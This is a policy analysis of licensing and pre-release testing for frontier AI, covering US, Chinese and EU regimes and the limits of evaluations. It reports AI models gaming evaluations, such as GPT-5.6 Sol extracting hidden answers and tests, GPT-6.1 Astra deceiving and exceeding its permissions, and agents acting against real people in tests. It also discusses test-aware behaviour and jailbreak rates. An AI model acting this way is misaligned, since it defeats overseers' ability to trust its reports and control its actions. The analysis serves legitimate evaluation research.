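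A developer that can't predict its model's failures also takes a risk when it sells the model, so this uncertainty doesn't clearly favour release. A regulator could make a narrower finding than "safe", for example that testers tried for six weeks to get the model's help with a biological weapon and failed.

Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise model-based rules as well, argue that the cost of complying with use-based rules can deter businesses from adopting AI, and cite the EU AI Act and several state bills as examples. Use-based rules work badly, too, when no user intended the harm, as in the Hugging Face breach.

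### A veto in political hands

Castro argues that technical decisions become political once companies need permission. In 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War, and officials would have had far more leverage if they could have held up all its new models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, worries that the conditions for approval could change over time. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later one might ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

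The left has similar fears about the voluntary framework that the Trump administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

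Such cases can arise without an approval statute, however. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls drug-style approval deeply flawed but the informal system worse. Under a statute, officials would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, and companies could appeal. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure and access to the courts, and might let Congress overturn restrictions.

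Good procedure reduces the danger that officials will use their approval power to make unwritten demands, but does not remove it. Alder's developer earns about $40 million a week from its AI models. If a review holds up a model worth that much, the company may accept such a demand instead of spending months in court. Officials have less to bargain with when the law gives fewer reasons for refusing a model and sets a shorter deadline.

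### Losing ground to China

Under the June order, cybersecurity policy should enhance "global AI dominance." Castro warns that an approval rule would burden American companies while foreign ones kept working, and that attackers could download foreign open-weight models. If so, an American rule can delay attackers' access only until foreign developers catch up.

But an approval rule need not slow American research. If Alder's engineers can use the model internally while officials test it, the company loses a month of sales but can still start on Alder 2 on time. If the rule also covers internal use, the engineers lose a month of Alder's help with research.

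The objection is much stronger against a pace limit that applied only in the United States, because such a limit would use up some of the country's lead every month. The AI Futures Project would use up part of the lead to gain time for safety research. Whether that is wise depends on how large the lead is and whether China would agree to limits too.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone speaks or publishes. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, starts its argument from the reader's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised, rather than from the machine. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office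 for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it.

Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible government argument that readers have a right only to whatever a regulated model produces. In that case, the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. Barthold also compares a developer's choice of training data and safeguards with a newspaper editor's choices, which the First Amendment protects.

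Courts have not decided whether a language model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot had exchanged messages with a teenager just before his suicide. The judge said the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case later settled. In another dispute, xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law would silence views the state disliked, according to the Cato Institute's *Colorado’s AI Law Hands Government Control Over Speech* (2026).

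In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect an approval rule to survive a court challenge. They think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights, and would allow licensing with enough procedural protection. They are less hopeful about secrecy rules for AI research, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to block publication. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research could face similar difficulties.

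In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove that the law does not protect the film. If judges applied the same test to AI, Jayapal's framework would be hard to defend because it would require the developer to prove safety.

The strength of the free-speech objection also depends on what the examiners check. A condition about a model's political answers comes close to censorship, but requirements to protect weights from theft or to keep agents out of other people's networks concern security and conduct, and a company would find it hard to present them as limits on speech.

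### Authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that compulsory approval would therefore require a new statute. A Lawfare discussion with Dean Ball reached the same conclusion about the president's power to make companies submit to tests.

A statute would give the agency the authority, but the agency might still act too slowly. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. If that took 18 months while training compute grew fourfold a year, compute would grow eightfold before a new threshold applied. Congress could allow faster changes, but that would give officials more of the discretion that opponents fear.

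### What opponents would do instead

Few of these critics want the government to do nothing. Castro would give CAISI more money to test models by agreement with their developers. Most large developers already cooperate. By June 2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had agreements to test models before deployment with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A Washington Examiner opinion article describes CAISI as an early warning system that can work without licences. But under a voluntary system, a developer can decline a test or release the model whatever the result. A Cato Institute analysis of a bill on AI standards raises the opposite concern, that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government contracts or courts start to rely on them.

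Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits. Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests, withheld the model from general release and gave a small group of companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. Where a company is less careful, Lyons expects court cases to show which capabilities and design choices cause injury, and expects the industry to develop standards from those cases.

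Lawsuits work best when a victim can trace the harm to one company and the company can pay. After an attack with an engineered virus, the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used, and the damage could exceed the developer's worth. Companies can also settle before a court explains what they should have done, as happened in the Character.AI case. Barthold's free-speech argument is also a problem for anyone who prefers liability to licensing, because a developer could use it against a lawsuit over what its model said.

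Congress or a state could strengthen liability by defining a clear legal duty. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and let the attorney general seek damages if they failed. ARI argues that complying with a federal safety law should not shield a company from such claims.

Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They see AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly, because businesses need years to reorganise their work around it. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for businesses to adapt. But freely available software tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems than attackers had.

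The two would pay security experts to find flaws, use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. These measures work against any attacker, including one using a foreign model. An approval rule depends on there being only a few large developers, so it could fail suddenly if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

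Trump's June order includes some of this work, such as a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws and better tools for rural hospitals and community banks. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the U.S. government has a poor record of investing in resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to act together. These defences also take years to build, and a review before release could give the people building them more time.

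### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's similar S.B. 315 rely on disclosure, with some auditing. All three let developers remove sensitive details from the safety plans they publish. The table is based on CSIS's comparison.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | As in California | Required |
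| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The California and New York bills both required outside audits at one stage, but legislators removed the requirement as industry objected. This weakens the case that audits can replace approval, since some of the companies that would avoid approval have also resisted audits.

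ARI's main criticism is that none of these laws requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate. Suppose Alder's developer publishes a plan to block "most" requests for attack code and follows it. An attacker may still need only one request to get through. An auditor can report the weakness, but without a required standard the company may be free to leave it unfixed. In the summer of 2026 ARI made the same criticism of every proposal at the time. Jayapal's framework, published in October, is an exception.

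Disclosure can still change companies' behaviour, because customers, insurers and journalists can compare published plans, and a false statement is easier to punish than a careless decision. But CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

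### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four things:

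- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensuring that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

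Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said its layers of audit should give people more confidence in the technology. On paper it goes further than the California and New York laws, because it includes outside audits and a promise to fix the problems they find. It also applies during training, before a model reaches customers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the document leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law.

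But the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The four commitments do not include publishing the audit reports or delaying a model until its faults are fixed.

In May 2024 leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic the highest grade for keeping them, a B-minus, and gave the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Under the new accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may find it harder to grade compliance.

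## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

An approval rule works only if examiners can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones before customers use them. The examiners can make some mistakes, since a check that catches only one dangerous model in five can still be worthwhile. Its value depends on how many dangerous models it catches and how many harmless ones it delays.

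### What a capability test measures

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model a harmful task in an isolated environment and record whether it succeeds. They usually switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it could do for an attacker who got past them. The result also depends on which software tools the model can use and how many tokens (fragments of text) it is allowed to read and write.

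Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of cyber test. The simpler kind is a puzzle in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

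A success proves that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or got stuck on something unrelated. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. On The Last Ones, the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

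### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the model's horizon is two hours.

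In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to score it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
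|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a law forbade the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual method and fail under the other two. Even the usual method can't show that the model is under the limit, because its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

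A regulator would have trouble choosing between these methods. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so there is good reason to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, and breaking into hidden files is itself a useful skill for an attacker. A law could set the scoring method in advance, but if it counted cheating as failure, a developer whose model was close to the limit would have a reason not to prevent cheating, since every cheat would lower the model's score.

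METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but an official who approved the model for the same reasons would be relying partly on the developer's own scores.

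The time a task takes people is also an uneven scale for measuring AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes with a much smaller improvement in ability than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

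Evaluators don't have enough hard tasks to test the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates cyber horizons from a set of puzzles that includes only six puzzles lasting eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without that limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

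METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to score them, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

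Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like this that METR's chart greatly overestimates how long a real research task AI can handle, partly because benchmark designers choose tasks with clear-cut answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. But if Naam is right, a regulator that set a limit on the length of AI research tasks a model can complete in tests would hold back some models that could not do the work it feared.

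### What approval of an earlier version is worth

After the April test, Anthropic gave AISI a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. AISI reports that the checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a difference of three or more completions, in either direction, would arise by chance about 26 percent of the time. Evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement in the completion rate from 30 to 60 percent. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of a change, because no model had completed that range before.

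The Decoder reports that Anthropic also supplied the newer checkpoint to its partners. If a regulator had approved Mythos Preview in April based on AISI's first results, those partners would soon have been using, under the same name, a version the regulator had never examined.

The law could limit approval to the exact weights that examiners tested, and a digital fingerprint of the files would show whether the developer had changed them. Every update would then need another review, with the workload described earlier. It would take less work to repeat the automated tests on each new version and call in human examiners only when the results changed. Each test would have to be run enough times to detect a change.

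An approval can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Customers may give the model better tools or a larger token budget than the examiners did, and AISI expects scores on its ranges to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. For a hosted model, the regulator could approve a maximum token budget and make the developer enforce it, but nobody could enforce that limit on downloaded weights.

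### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with modern security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

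The models had to gain administrative control of the research section of the network, and AISI did not tell them how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The result is good evidence that a test can distinguish between models. But Zero Energy gave no early warning, because one model failed every time and the next succeeded every time. A regulator would prefer a range that models complete gradually more often as they improve. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

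AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better software around the model or human help could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack in other ways, because the range had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

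The security firm Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra in September and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in all 11 attempts. Both findings can be correct because the targets were different, but an official who had read Irregular's sentence as a general limit on the model's ability would have been wrong.

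OpenAI dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the worst. Its "Critical" level for cyber ability includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After early tests in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and in September it classified the model as Critical. A regulator could do the same and treat a model as dangerous unless tests show otherwise. As models outgrow the available tests, however, this rule would apply to nearly every new frontier model, and approval would depend mainly on how well the safeguards work.

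### How many trials it takes

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers need to know how often safeguards fail, because safeguards have to work nearly every time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so it might catch the attacker before then.

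Testers need many trials to show that a failure rate is very low. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

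The table gives the exact number of trials. The last column uses $168 per trial, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $503,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | $503 million |

A developer that spends $300 million training a model such as Alder could afford $5 million for 30,000 trials. The median Zero Energy run took 15.4 hours, so 30,000 runs would take about 19 days if 1,000 ran at once. Tests with a single request and reply would be far quicker and cheaper. If the model failed one trial, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

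The trials must also be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve. If testers write 300 prompts and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 trials but may learn little more than they would from the original 300. Attackers also search for prompts that work and share them, so a weakness that testers would hit once in 100,000 random attempts could become the method that every attacker uses.

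Realistic test conditions can also be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened controls on this access after agents acted against real people during a test. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. These restrictions make the tests safer but less like a real attack.

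Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A service that received a million harmful requests a day would answer about 100 of them. That might be tolerable for simple attack code but not for instructions to make a biological virus. Several safeguards together can achieve a lower rate. If a request must get past three safeguards that each miss 1 in 100, only one in a million gets through, and testers could check each safeguard with about 300 trials. This works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons, but one clever prompt might defeat all three.

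### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for testing

The strongest evidence in favour of testing is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after its own tests. The company had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

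According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

These tests changed a major commercial decision. They also revealed behaviour that nobody had requested, which is harder to test for than an ability because testers can't just tell the model to show it. Part of the evidence was that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. A regulator could make the same comparison without first deciding how much deception is acceptable.

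But the previous version may not be a good standard. Mint notes that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations install. Those attacks were simulated, and OpenAI released the model. Small declines in safety, like small gains in capability, could also add up unnoticed if a regulator compared each model only with the one before.

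The shelving also does not show how many flawed models pass such tests. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself, and the press accounts do not name the two evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as Zvi's *AI #196* notes.

Test results are clearer when a model is well short of dangerous. METR earlier judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on previous models, with a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the 24-hour limit imagined above, so a large measurement error would not have changed the decision. A regulator could clear models like this quickly and spend its time on the few that come close to a threshold.

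Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If a future model had a much cleaner record, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

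METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see all of it, but would still have to interpret it.

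### How to find out what evaluators miss

Researchers could measure directly how often evaluators miss a dangerous model. A developer would secretly train a dangerous ability into some models, teach them to hide it, and mix them with ordinary ones. Evaluators would examine the whole set within the normal deadline, without knowing which models had been altered. If they identified all of 29 altered models, researchers could use the formula above to conclude with 95 percent confidence that evaluators miss fewer than one in ten models of that kind. The share of ordinary models flagged by mistake would indicate how often a review delays a harmless product.

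A planted ability might be easier to find than one that emerges in normal training, so regulators would also need evidence from real releases. They could keep a copy of every model they approve and test it again a year later, with better tools and larger budgets. If the later tests often found dangers that the first tests had ruled out, approvals would have to expire within months, and governments would have to rely much more on being able to stop a model already in use.

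## How approval regimes have worked in practice

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by two features. The regulator requires a company to test its product, and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, usually selling the product. Each feature strengthens the other, because a company that can't sell without the regulator's consent has a strong reason to run the tests the regulator wants.

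By this definition, China has had an approval regime for public chatbots since 2023. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI leave most decisions to the company, and Americans disagree about whether their government has an approval regime. Drug and aircraft regulators have much longer records.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if they offer a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. As written, this requirement looks like a formality, because the rule refers back to a 2022 regulation that gave companies 10 working days after launch to register a recommendation algorithm.

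The practice is much stricter, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Most companies begin with the old registration, which is easy. Public-facing products then go through a second procedure:

- The company tests its own model and submits a report, along with its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
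- It gives the provincial internet office accounts for testing the model before launch.
- If officials are not satisfied, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
- The regulator publishes the successful filing.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang says many firms merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks officials treat registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until the model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers support Sheehan's view, though the lawyers contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices run the tests or just pass documents to Beijing.

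The number of services cleared has grown quickly from 190 in August 2024. The regulator accepted 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The average rose from 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. Another 955 applications that run on a model already on the list had gone through a simpler local registration.

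These figures are not a count of Chinese models or AI companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also don't show how many models officials turned away, because the regulator publishes only successes. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but some companies may keep doing this for a long time.

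Officials in Beijing, the city with the most filings, announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The average presumably excludes companies that have not yet completed the process. Even so, China has cleared hundreds of services a year in a growing industry, which counts against the argument that no agency could keep up. The regulator may have needed shortcuts. In 2024 a lawyer said it was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

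### What Chinese officials check

China's approval regime mostly checks for forbidden speech. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) describes a draft national standard from May 2024 that lists 31 risks, with political content first. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The model must refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, all of which concern political or discriminatory content. NetEase, which helps other companies comply, advises them to aim for 97 percent because provincial officials often demand more than the standard requires.

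A model can therefore pass while answering almost one in 20 of the questions it should refuse. That rate may suit a censor, who wants forbidden answers to be rare and can punish users who spread them, but it would be far too high for questions about how to make a virus. The draft also doesn't require developers to try to trick the model into answering, although officials run their own tests and keep the contents secret.

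Dangerous capabilities get little attention. In an earlier technical document, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, told developers to watch for long-term risks such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but gave no details. The May 2024 draft dropped the reference.

The regime also covers only public services, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without filing. Bit Wise expects some companies to concentrate on business customers or launch abroad while they wait. The Chinese experience is therefore good evidence that a government can examine AI products before launch and hold some back, but it provides very little evidence about whether officials can recognise a model that could cause a catastrophe.

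### The European Union's conformity assessments

Under the EU AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The company documents its risk management, its data checks, its provisions for human oversight, and its measures for accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

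For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself and no official approves the result. An independent body is involved for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat conformity assessment as a different kind of entry rule from approval.

The Act sensibly requires a new assessment for substantial modifications, but not for changes that the company planned and assessed at the outset. This could reduce the workload for software that changes every month, provided the company can predict what an update will do, which developers of frontier models often can't.

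Nobody knows yet how well this works. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, which were not delayed. Developers have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

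These powers apply to models already on sale, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. In that respect, European law is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Jayapal's framework. By early December the Commission had held the powers for only four months, which is too short to judge whether it would use them against a large American company.

### The American executive order

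The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 offers developers a government review of a model's cyber abilities. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

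Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", though they could offer much less time. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for the model.

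The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to the section on model releases. It does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic on 12 June.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls made the government's request for a preview hard to refuse.

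The GPT-5.6 case came close to Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval. Officials learned about the model's capabilities before the launch, and OpenAI waited for their consent before selling it widely. The government had much of the power of a licensing agency, but without the usual procedures. No rule required OpenAI to wait, and no published standard specified what the company had to show.

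The framework that the administration completed in August could have supplied those procedures, but officials told a handful of technology companies that it would not be made public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that officials had not briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that officials' preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, and that groups on both left and right want the document published.

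Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen. That doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret, because the administration could publish the deadlines, the name of the official who decides and the way to appeal without revealing any test questions. Secrecy also gives up one of the main benefits of approval, which is that companies can prepare for it. A drug company can plan years in advance for the trials the regulator will expect, but an AI developer that hasn't seen the standard can't prepare to meet it.

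Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews find problems. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Altman called the process "productive".

The White House accord of September did not add an approval step. At a meeting on 3 December, its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

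### Drug approval

American drug regulation began with a 1906 law that let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove dangerous ones. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

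That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. A company applied to sell the sedative in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate. She kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the review period. The company withdrew its application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Congress then required the FDA's approval for every new drug, as well as proof that the drug worked. OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release a model if the agency missed its deadline, would have the same weakness as the 1938 law.

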